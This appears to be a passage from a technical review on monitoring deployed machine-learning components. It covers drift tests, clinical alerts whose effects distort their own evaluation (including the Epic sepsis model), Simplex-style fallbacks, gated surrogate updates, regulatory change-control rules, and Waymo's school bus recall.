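Zheng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated weight on a spring, a simulated pendulum and a collection of 12,852 simulated faults in a 39-node power grid. They compared it with a test on the raw inputs and with a classifier that predicts stability. Two reduced versions of their own method either only reconstructed the movements or only spread out the codes. The table shows false alarms under a harmless shift, which should be near 10%, followed by missed alarms under a harmful one:

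| Method | Spring | Pendulum | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 100%, 47% | 100%, 0% | 1%, 18% |
| Classifier | 17%, 0% | 83%, 56% | 100%, 0% |
| Reconstruction only | 100%, 54% | 0%, 100% | 11%, 0% |
| Even spread only | 100%, 0% | 13%, 90% | 12%, 71% |
| Learning to Test | 14%, 0% | 13%, 2% | 10%, 1% |

Only the full method did well on all three systems. On the spring system, the test on raw inputs raised a false alarm every time because the frequency of the force had changed, even though the proportion of dangerous movements stayed near 8%.

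The power grid results are less convincing, partly because reconstruction alone did just as well. The classifier's false alarms probably arose because its test flagged any difference from the baseline, and the safe batches contained fewer unstable cases than the baseline. A test for increases only might have avoided them. Every test batch also contained the same 950 stable cases as the comparison set, so the experiment left out the ordinary variation between batches of stable cases.

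### An assumption that nobody can check in deployment

The method assumes that the proportion of stable and unstable cases can change after deployment, but that the distribution of codes within each group stays the same. Checking this assumption would require knowing which new cases are unstable, and the method is designed for situations where that information is missing. In the power grid experiment, the assumption held automatically because Zheng and colleagues changed only the proportion of unstable cases.

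They prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the new inputs lie outside the range in the recordings, two systems could behave identically on every recorded input but differently on the new ones, with only one of them being safe. Any monitor that receives only inputs would be equally likely to raise an alarm for either system.

A partial failure of the assumption can be harmless if the system is far from its limit. If the true unstable fraction is 15% and the tolerance is 10%, the margin is 5 percentage points, so the method would start to miss the danger if a third of the unstable cases came to have codes like those of stable cases. Zheng and colleagues tested this calculation by altering the codes by known amounts, and their results agreed with it.

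Zheng and colleagues could check the assumption in their simulations because they knew the outcomes. It held well enough for two harmless shifts of the spring system. But when they increased the force, the codes of unstable cases moved by 9 to 20 times the distance from the middle of the safe range to its edge. The method raised early alarms in that experiment, but they attribute these to the changed codes, not to a change in the proportion of dangerous movements. A similar change in another system could hide a danger.

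Zheng and colleagues also tried two ways to count dangerous movements in the spring system. The first simulated some of the 2,000 new cases. It kept false alarms under control however many cases it simulated, and more simulations made it better at detecting small increases above the tolerance. The second used a learned model of the movement, which needed no new simulations but predicted too few dangerous movements, so it often missed a harmful shift near the limit. The researchers recommend counting simulated failures whenever the simulations take an acceptable amount of computing. Simulating a sample of cases is therefore usually the better choice for engineers who can still run an emulator's original program.

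Learning to Test also needs recordings of unstable cases, which may be rare in a well-run plant, and it tests one batch at a time. Engineers who ran it daily at its 10% false-alarm rate should expect about three false alarms a month, even if its assumption held. Zheng and colleagues leave continuous monitoring to future work.

### What practitioners watch

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 academic publications and 36 other sources, such as theses, company blogs and software documentation. The most common monitoring targets were model performance, data drift and anomalies (rare, unusual inputs). Practice-oriented sources focused more on declining performance, while academic publications more often covered safety, especially in vehicles and other physical systems.

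The methods tended to be simple. Of the 136 sources, 28 used accuracy as a performance measure. For data drift, 19 sources used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. It usually examines one variable at a time, so it can miss new combinations of familiar values. MMD and the cumulative sum test each appeared in one source for detecting data drift. These counts probably understate the use of specialised methods, because Naveed and colleagues excluded studies that presented only a new drift detector.

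Nearly half of the sources described monitoring that needs no correct answers. This makes it quick to install but largely unable to detect concept drift. Only one source monitored business value and user engagement, which are outcomes of the wider system.

More alarms do not necessarily make monitoring better. In Leest and colleagues' review of 94 studies, engineers report that two-sample tests raise too many alarms when nobody has defined normal variation. Many teams instead write their own rules, such as an alarm when the share of one customer group changes by more than 10%. These rules can capture useful knowledge of the system, but engineers often record the reasons for them only in chat messages or private notes. A colleague who receives the alarm a year later may not know whether the 10% threshold came from a safety requirement or a guess.

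## When acting on a prediction changes the data used to check it

Once hospital staff act on a model's predictions, outcomes become a misleading check on those predictions, because successful treatment prevents the event that would have confirmed an alert. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes may therefore not be safer than one that looks only at inputs.

### How a good alert comes to look bad

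Suppose a deterioration alert flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate under usual care without the alert. Its precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the event, in this case 60%. The developers can measure this in shadow mode. When the hospital switches the alert on, doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 30 of the 60 events. The records now show 30 events and 70 apparent false alarms, so the measured precision falls to 30%. Of those 70 patients, 40 are real false alarms and 30 stayed well because of the alert.

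If $p$ is the true precision and $s$ is the share of events that treatment prevents, then

$$p_{\text{measured}} = p\,(1 - s).$$

The records supply only the left-hand side, so very different situations can look the same:

| Situation | True precision | Events prevented | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 60% | none | 60% |
| Doctors act on the alert | 60% | half | 30% |
| The model gets worse and doctors respond less | 40% | a quarter | 30% |
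| The model is unchanged but treatment gets worse | 60% | a quarter | 45% |

In the third row, the model has got worse, but its measured precision is the same as in the second. In the fourth row, measured precision rises from 30% to 45% because 15 more patients deteriorated. No drift statistic calculated from these records can distinguish the cases, however long the monitoring continues.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (June 2026) shows the same effect in a simulation using a published model based on health records. The researchers marked some flagged patients as newly treated and deleted some of their adverse outcomes. They then measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than one without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC fell significantly as treatment became more frequent and more effective,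 although the model's real predictive ability had not changed. A hospital that concluded from this fall that the model had become worse might abandon a good model.

The bias can also make a model look better than it is. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, tends to come out too high. Patients who go without treatment are usually at lower risk, so they do well whether or not the model judged them correctly.

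### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from health records, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on data from 38,455 past stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model calculated a risk score every 15 minutes.

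The AUC was 0.63, substantially below the developer's figure. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity, the share of cases it caught, was 33%, and its precision was about 12%. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

Successful treatment can hardly explain such a low sensitivity. For the true figure to have been 60%, alerts would have had to prevent about 1,720 more cases of sepsis, twice as many as the model correctly flagged. The definition of sepsis matters more. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level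 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently:

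| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, range across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better everywhere, but its alerts may have influenced the labels. The study counted an infection as suspected only if a doctor had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to do both. If the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the visit is then labeled as sepsis and the alert is counted as correct. In the example of 100 flagged patients, 10 such cases among the 40 real false alarms would raise measured precision from 30% to 40%.

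Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. They offer two reasons for thinking the effect was small: the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. Neither reason is conclusive. Alerts that prevented some cases and created labels for others could leave the overall rate unchanged, and the old alerts may have influenced the historical rate. The new version's advantage is probably real, because it is large and appears at all four sites, but its exact size is uncertain.

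### Retraining on the altered records

A hospital that sees precision fall from 60% to 30% may decide to retrain the model. Suppose the system sends an alert whenever the predicted risk is above 50%. In the new records, only 30% of patients like the 100 in the example deteriorated, so the retrained model predicts a 30% risk for such patients and no longer flags them. Doctors then stop treating them early, and 60 in 100 deteriorate again. If each retraining uses only the latest records, the next one restores the alerts and the one after that removes them.

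A gradual response stops this alternation but still leaves an error. Suppose doctors pay more attention to higher predictions, so that for a predicted risk $r$ treatment prevents a share $5r/6$ of the events. At 60%, that is half of them, as before. Each retraining then produces the prediction

$$r_{\text{new}} = 0.6\left(1 - \tfrac{5}{6}r\right).$$

The predictions start at 60%, change to 30%, 45% and 37.5%, and eventually settle at 40%. Predicted and recorded risk then agree exactly, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. But treatment now prevents only 20 events per 100 patients, compared with 30 under the original model.

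*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains the general mechanism. An existing score influences outcomes through the treatment it triggers. A new score fitted to those outcomes is correct only while the old score is still in use, so replacing the old score makes the new one miscalibrated. The developers of SPARRA, a Scottish score for the risk of emergency hospital admission, faced this problem with their fourth version because family doctors could already see and act on the third (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*).

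Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated the damage with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They simulated doctors who followed the predictions to varying degrees and treatments that worked to varying degrees, always setting the model to catch 90% of cases:

- After one retraining, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the event whom it correctly leaves unflagged.
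- When developers trained a new model for deaths after an alert for kidney injury had come into use, the new model lost 8% to 15%.
- When both models were in use at once, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

The second result means a hospital can have this problem even if it never retrains a model, because each new model learns from records that earlier alerts have influenced. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case, and suggested that hospitals may need to record when a model has influenced a patient's care.

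Evidence from a real alert suggests a smaller effect. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, the Canadian deterioration alert, asked the clinicians about them, and then simulated retraining. In the simulation closest to what they observed, an alert saved the patient 10% of the time. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, although the changes added up over time. The work is a conference poster about one hospital, and it is difficult to judge from a chart whether an alert prevented an event. Still, it suggests that the largest losses in Vaid and colleagues' simulations require alerts much more effective than CHARTwatch appears to be.

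Colacci and colleagues also tried leaving flagged patients who had no event out of the retraining data, since treatment may have altered their outcomes. They report that this may help but can also introduce the opposite error. In the example, it would remove 70 patients and leave the 30 who deteriorated, so the group's recorded risk would be 100% instead of 60%.

### False alarms that come true

An alert can also cause the event it predicts. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that wrongly classifies an intensive care patient as terminally ill. Doctors switch to palliative care, the patient dies, and the prediction appears correct in the record. A model retrained on this record learns to repeat the mistake. The paper calls this error amplification and distinguishes it from cases where doctors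 prevent the predicted event, which makes a correct prediction look wrong.

Even a low false-alarm rate can corrupt the labels when the event is rare. If 100 of 10,000 patients would die without the model, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 99 false alarms among the other 9,900. If acting on those alarms caused all 99 patients to die, the model would account for almost half of the recorded deaths.

Adam and colleagues simulated this worst case on about 31,000 intensive care records, updating the model every year for two decades. The model's accuracy on true outcomes declined, but its apparent accuracy could stay stable or improve, because it was increasingly predicting the consequences of its own errors. A shadow trial cannot reveal this problem, because its predictions are hidden from clinicians and so do not affect care.

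The threshold with the best initial score gave a false-alarm rate of 19%. A threshold with a slightly lower score cut this to 9%, and the model then performed better in later years. Simple models also deteriorated less than large networks when false alarms were common, because they were less able to learn the corrupted labels. Dropping every flagged patient before retraining was the crudest method for cleaning the data and worked best, but the model then learns nothing new about the patients it rates as most at risk.

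### Withholding some alerts at random

The most direct way to learn what would have happened without an alert is to withhold some alerts at random. When a patient's score crosses the threshold, the software sends the alert with a probability of, say, 90%, and otherwise records it without sending it. Because the selection is random, the patients whose alerts are withheld are comparable to the rest, and the share of them who deteriorate is an unbiased estimate of the model's precision under usual care.

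Measuring a precision of 60% to within ten percentage points this way requires withholding alerts for about 92 patients. About 55 of those patients would deteriorate, and if alerts prevent half of all events, about 28 of the 55 would have stayed well with an alert. The measurement also takes time, since a hospital that withholds one alert in ten would need to flag about 920 patients.

In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) try to get more information from each trial by including the treated group, which the standard method discards. They weight this group to resemble patients who had no treatment. Pooling the two groups without weighting can select the wrong model, because it favours models that give high scores to the patients whom treatment helps least. If half the patients are treated, only a quarter of the weight in the pooled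 AUC comes from comparisons between untreated patients. Chen and colleagues calculate the weights in two ways, one based on each patient's estimated risk without treatment and one on the estimated effect of treatment, and average the two results. In their experiments, this selected the better model more reliably than using the untreated group alone, but it depends on good estimates of both the untreated risk and the effect of treatment.

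A hospital could first check whether its predictions change outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a yes-or-no test for this that requires intervening in a limited number of cases. The hospital can repeat the test later, in case doctors have come to trust an alert more or less.

A full trial may last a year or more, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* warns that the model may be out of date by the end. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) gives conditions under which data from an earlier trial can be used to estimate or put bounds on the effect of an updated model that was not tested in that trial.

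Hospitals can also pause the alert for everyone. This gives unbiased data without randomisation, but Chen and colleagues note that it leaves the team that responds to alerts with nothing to do. Every patient also goes without the alert during the pause.

### Using untreated patients without a trial

If a hospital will not withhold alerts, it can look at flagged patients whom doctors happened not to treat. They are rarely typical. Suppose half of the 100 flagged patients look visibly ill and doctors treat 80% of them, but only 20% of the others:

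| Group | Patients | Would deteriorate without treatment | Untreated | Events among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly ill | 50 | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| Others | 50 | 20 | 40 | 16 |

Among the 50 untreated patients there are 24 events, which suggests a precision of 48% instead of 60%. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each patient's contribution by the probability of going untreated, which is 0.2 for the visibly ill and 0.8 for the others:

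$$\frac{8/0.2 + 16/0.8}{10/0.2 + 40/0.8} = \frac{60}{100}.$$

The correction rests on two assumptions. The first is that some patients of every kind go untreated. Chen and colleagues point out that this fails when treatment depends on a fixed threshold, and Feng and colleagues note that it is more likely to fail the more accurate the model is. If only one visibly ill patient in 100 went untreated, that patient would count 100 times and the estimate would be very unstable. The second assumption is that the records contain every factor that affects both treatment and outcome. If a nurse calls a doctor because a patient looks grey, and nobody writes this down, the weights are wrong and the error cannot be detected from the data.

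Feng and colleagues compared several monitoring methods in simulations of a model that predicts hospital readmission, where the possible treatment was an early follow-up appointment. A monitor that ignored treatment was the fastest to raise an alarm when the whole population changed, partly because measured precision had already dropped when the model came into use, but it was among the slowest in other cases.

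The method that consistently detected most changes used a model that predicts each patient's risk with and without the appointment. The monitor compares the outcome with the prediction for the treatment the patient received, so it needs no weights. It still assumes that the records contain every relevant factor, and its result is harder to interpret than precision. Randomised data sped up detection for some changes and slowed it for others.

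### A model that never acts

Another option is to run a second model alongside the active one without showing anyone its predictions. These predictions cannot influence care, but the active model's alerts still influence the outcomes used to evaluate the second model.

Suppose an active model and a silent model each flag 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Both models flag 50 of the same patients, including 30 who would deteriorate. The hospital treats everyone the active model flags, which halves the number who deteriorate. The active model then has 30 events among its 100 patients, so its measured precision is 30%. The silent model has 15 events among the shared patients and 30 among the others, so its measured precision is 45%. The silent model looks much better, although the two are equally good. If the hospital acted on the silent model's flags instead, the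 scores would be reversed.

In Wong and colleagues' 2026 comparison, prevented cases would therefore have counted more heavily against the new version, while cultures and antibiotics prompted by its alerts would have counted in its favour. A silent model is more useful for explaining a change in performance. If both models get worse among patients whom neither would have flagged for treatment, the alerts are probably not the cause.

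### Whether a hospital may withhold alerts

Random withholding may deny a warning to someone who needs it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. Staff may also have come to depend on an alert. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the Epic model silently but judged this infeasible because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

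However, a trial that withholds an alert from some patients harms them only if the alert does more good than harm, and for many alerts nobody has established that. The 2026 study of the Epic model did not measure the model's effect on deaths. At the threshold the researchers used, at least 74% of flagged patients did not have sepsis, and false alarms can lead to unnecessary antibiotics or take attention away from other patients. When experts are uncertain whether an alert does more good than harm, a trial does not knowingly give either group worse care. Patients without an alert still receive the usual care, and an independent committee can stop the trial if one group does clearly worse.

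Such trials are feasible. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes a trial of CONCERN, a warning system based on nurses' records. The trial randomised groups instead of individual patients. Preliminary results, not yet peer-reviewed, suggested that the system reduced mortality by 35.6%.

If further evidence confirmed a benefit of that size, uncertainty would no longer be a reason to withhold alerts, and a hospital could hardly justify withholding them just to keep its monitoring data unbiased. It might still withhold some alerts for patients just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain, but data from those patients would reveal little about the model's accuracy at the highest scores.

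## Fallback, retraining and renewed approval

After an alarm, the host system may need to switch to a safe way of operating within seconds, while the developers may need weeks or months to repair the component. A drift monitor that takes a month to raise an alarm can prompt a repair but is too slow to prevent an accident. A component that can cause harm quickly therefore also needs a monitor that checks each situation as it arises.

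### A monitor, a backup and a switch

Run-time assurance means supervising a component during use and taking control away from it before it causes harm. In one established design, the Simplex architecture, engineers add three parts to the learned controller:

- A monitor watches for an imminent violation of a safety limit.
- A backup controller, usually simpler and easier to verify, continuously calculates a safe command.
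- A switch passes control to the backup when the monitor detects danger.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose of a fallback is to limit the learned controller's authority, so that it acts only while the assumptions that support its use still hold. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch, but not the learned controller itself. The protection covers only the dangers that the monitor checks for.

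### Acting while recovery is still possible

The switch is useful only if

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{switch}} + T_{\text{recover}} < T_{\text{harm}},$$

where $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the first detectable sign of danger to the harm itself if nothing intervenes.

Suppose a steering network lets a car drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second, and the hazard begins 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. The monitor needs 0.6 seconds to confirm that the car has crossed a warning line, the switch takes 0.1 seconds, and the backup needs 0.8 seconds to stop the drift. In these 1.5 seconds the car moves up to 0.75 metres, so the warning line must be less than 0.75 metres from the centre. With the line at one metre, the car could reach the hazard even if every part worked as designed. At a drift of one metre per second, no warning line would be early enough, so the monitor should measure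 the car's sideways speed as well as its position.

A better backup gives the learned controller more freedom. If the backup could stop the drift in 0.4 seconds, the warning line could move out to almost 0.95 metres. A backup's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can bring the system back to its target. If engineers can only prove a small region, the switch has to act early and often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots by recalculating the region for the current conditions and choosing between several backups. In the researchers' tests, the design kept the system safe when they introduced faults, and it also protected a system whose main controller had learned by imitation.

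Engineers can also check the backup's plan during use instead of proving the backup safe in advance. Before the system accepts a command from the learned controller, it predicts what would happen if the backup took over one step later. If the predicted path is safe, the system carries out the command and stores the path. Otherwise, it follows the last safe path it stored. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that these checks can replace the advance proof, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one of their case studies, the checks prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof still depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move, and the system has to finish each check in time.

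### How a fallback can fail

A fallback may fail under the same conditions as the component it replaces. If low sun hides the lane markings from the only camera, the steering network, the monitor and the backup can all get the car's position wrong, and the car may leave its lane without an alarm. As with the braking car's camera and radar, shared causes of failure can account for most of the remaining risk. Giving the monitor and backup a separate sensor may therefore improve safety more than making the network more accurate.

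Repeated switching is another danger. If the backup returns control as soon as the car is back inside the warning line, the network may soon steer it out again, and the car zigzags along the line. Switching between two controllers can therefore make the car unstable even if each works well alone. Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters, which adjust the learned controller's commands, can also cause this kind of rapid back-and-forth, called chattering. A common remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for switching to the backup, for example by requiring the car to stay within 0.2 metres of the centre for five seconds first.

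In the original Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added rules for handing control back to the network and a way to retrain it after it has caused a switch. They tried this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. The retrained network has not been through the earlier tests, so safety then depends even more on the monitor and backup.

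A human is often too slow to be the backup. In the lane example, a driver who needs 2.7 seconds to react and correct the steering would regain control 3.3 seconds after the warning, including detection time. By then the car would have drifted 1.65 metres, which is too far even if it was at the centre of the lane when the warning came. A driver who had stopped watching the road would probably need longer. Human takeover is more realistic when danger develops slowly, or when the system has already stopped the car.

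### Returning to the original program

An emulator can fall back on the program it imitates. *Using Machine Learning for Model Physics* (2020) describes a 2008 design that decides whether to do so for each calculation. A second network predicts the emulator's error. If the predicted error is below a threshold, the host uses the emulator's output, and otherwise it runs the original code. For an emulator of sunlight in the atmosphere, the host rejected less than 1% of the outputs in the validation data. The design greatly reduced the random error without adding bias. Unlike the output limits in the Chinese radiation emulator, it replaces a rejected output with the original program's answer.

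The error predictions can be less reliable for large errors, which is when the host most depends on them. *Probabilistic Emulation of the Community Radiative Transfer Model Using Machine Learning* (2025) reports this problem in an emulator of a program that calculates what a satellite should measure from a given atmosphere. Large errors were rare in the data. According to the paper, a threshold is still workable because higher predicted errors did go with higher actual errors. That result comes from test data, however, and both networks may fail to detect a state unlike anything in training. Random spot checks with the original program would help to find such cases.

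Frequent use of the fallback also reduces the gain in speed. If the emulator is $s$ times as fast as the original and a fraction $r$ of cases needs both, the overall speedup is

$$\frac{1}{1/s + r},$$

ignoring the time for the error network. The table compares the average speedup of the Chinese emulator with the roughly hundredfold speedup that Belochitski and Krasnopolsky give as the upper end for earlier radiation emulators:

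| Emulator's own speedup | 1% of cases fall back | 20% fall back | All fall back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.8 | 0.99 |

Even these averages may be too optimistic for a weather model. Such models divide the globe among many processors, which wait for one another at every step. If a typhoon makes all the columns on one processor fall back, the others have to wait while it runs the original code, even if less than 1% of columns worldwide fall back.

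A forecasting centre needs spare computing capacity to fall back from an emulator to the original code. Suppose the emulator shortens a forecast from 60 minutes to 50. If the centre uses the ten minutes saved for other calculations, a complete return to the original code will make the forecast ten minutes late. If it uses them for a finer grid, the delay will be longer, because the original code will have more columns to process. The centre can reserve the capacity, decide in advance which calculations to drop, or run the original code less often and on a coarser grid. It also has to keep the original code working with each new version of the weather model.

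In engineering design, the original program can take days to answer without endangering anyone. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate that estimates the air resistance of new car shapes and passes uncertain cases to a full flow simulation. Engineers often wait 6 to 36 hours before such a simulation starts. The delay is acceptable because they are still choosing a shape, but the same fallback would be too slow for a surrogate inside a control loop.

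Steering networks and hospital alerts have no original program to return to, so a car may have to slow down and stop, and a ward has to rely on its usual checks. The ward can do this only if staff have kept up those checks while the alert was running.

### An update in seven steps

A fallback gives developers time to repair the component, which they can do in this order:

1. They find the cause of the alarm and collect new cases. If a changed data format caused it, they repair the software and leave the component alone. If conditions have changed, they collect cases from the new regime with correct answers, and set some aside for testing.
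2. They retrain the component on old and new cases together. A network that trains only on new cases can lose its accuracy on the old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.
3. They test the old and new regimes separately. Suppose the error falls from 4 to 1 in the new regime but rises from 1 to 2 in the old one. With equal numbers of cases, the average improves from 2.5 to 1.5, although the component has become twice as inaccurate under the old conditions.
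4. They run the new version in shadow mode beside the current one. Cases where the two disagree are a good place to look for new faults.
5. They repeat the closed-loop tests, including the switch to the backup. The new version may bring the host into states that the old one never reached, and the backup may not be able to recover from them.
6. They release the update in stages, for example to 1% of a fleet and then to 10%. This limits the harm from a bad update but doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it early. If a fault appears once in 10,000 trips, a first stage of 1,000 trips has only about a 10% chance of revealing it.
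7. They keep the old version ready to run. Since its problems led to the update, they may have to restrict its use if they return to it, for example with a lower speed limit.

### Gated updates to a thermal-hydraulic surrogate

*Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) automated part of this process. The data came from a heated laboratory loop with the main components of a pressurised-water reactor, such as a pressure vessel and steam generators. The surrogate model uses the past 60 seconds of measurements and control signals to predict 77 quantities, including temperatures, pressures and flow rates, for the next ten seconds.

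Researchers trained seven types of network on data from normal operation, a power reduction and a simulated loss of electrical power. They chose the most accurate one as the first "champion", the only model allowed to supply forecasts, and tested it on recordings from two new regimes. In the first, a heat pipe near the top of the reactor vessel gave heat another way out, which changed how temperatures, pressures and flows depend on one another. The second followed an unfamiliar schedule of power and flow, with no new hardware.

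As the recordings played, the program compared each forecast with the measurements that followed. A mean absolute error of 5 counted as a warning and 8 as critical. Four warnings in a row allowed a small adjustment to the champion, and two critical results in a row started the training of "challengers" in the background. To become champion, a challenger had to pass these gates:

- Its mean error had to be at least 0.02 lower than the champion's.
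- Its RMSE, its 95th percentile and the average of its largest errors could not be worse.
- It could not cause more warnings or hit the output limits more often.

The program returned to the last stable champion if a forecast contained invalid numbers or if more than 2% of the outputs hit their limits. In the most elaborate version, five language-model agents also reviewed every step. They could propose or veto updates but could not bypass the gates. The table compares four of the seven versions:

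| Version | Mean absolute error | RMSE | Share of forecasts at or above the warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen surrogate | 7.06 | 35.4 | 56.8% |
| Fixed rules only | 6.54 | 34.6 | 46.4% |
| Scheduled background training | 6.96 | 35.2 | 54.1% |
| Background training and five agents | 5.72 | 33.2 | 35.8% |

The version with five agents reduced the mean error by 19% compared with the frozen surrogate. Over its six runs, challengers replaced the champion 13 times. The evidence that updating helped is reasonable for these two recordings, since the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero. The evidence that the agents helped is much weaker, because the intervals for the updating versions overlapped. The six runs came from only two regimes with three random seeds each, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform in a third regime.

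The RMSE, which gives large errors more weight, fell by only 6%, so the large errors hardly improved. The averages also combine temperatures, pressures and flow rates in their own units, so quantities with large numerical values can dominate. A safety assessment would need a separate limit for each quantity.

Lim and colleagues also checked for forgetting. On the original training data, the mean error fell from 2.91 for the first champion to 1.96 for the final champions, although some quantities got worse. This is good evidence against widespread forgetting. But the challengers had also trained on this data, so the result doesn't show how they would perform in a new experiment under the old conditions.

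Even the best version reached or exceeded its warning level in more than a third of cases. The researchers had switched off the rule for returning to an earlier model after persistent critical errors, so when no challenger passed the gates, the champion kept supplying forecasts however large its errors were. This was acceptable because the study used recordings and the forecasts controlled nothing. A plant that relied on the surrogate would need a fallback for those periods, and closed-loop tests if the forecasts influenced its operation.

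### Approval of changes and duties after sale

If a regulator approved the original component, the manufacturer may need a new approval for each update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices avoid some of these applications with a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without new marketing applications (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Some other changes still require a new application.

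For a hospital alert that flags deteriorating patients, a plan might allow retraining every six months with the same input variables and set a minimum sensitivity for each hospital. Using the alert for a new group of patients might be outside the plan. The plan should also explain how developers will handle the records of patients whose treatment changed because of an alert, since retraining on those records can make the model worse.

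The FDA issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025 and still listed it as final in February 2026. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's statement that guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan, and check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems, so the article should have little practical effect before December 2027.

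### Waymo's school bus recall

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

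The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, so a test of either part alone could easily have missed the fault. The filing does not specify whether the new prediction method was learned, but a retrained component could cause the same kind of failure.

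Waymo found the first known case through monitoring on 22 September, about a week after the software came into wide use. Engineers identified the cause in October, and after validation the company released a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritized moving out of the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

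The cars kept operating during the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the release. On 20 November, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving in the district while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, according to a district official quoted in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The company did restrict operations in 2026, when its cars were at risk of driving into floodwater. NHTSA (2026) describes tighter weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a permanent one.

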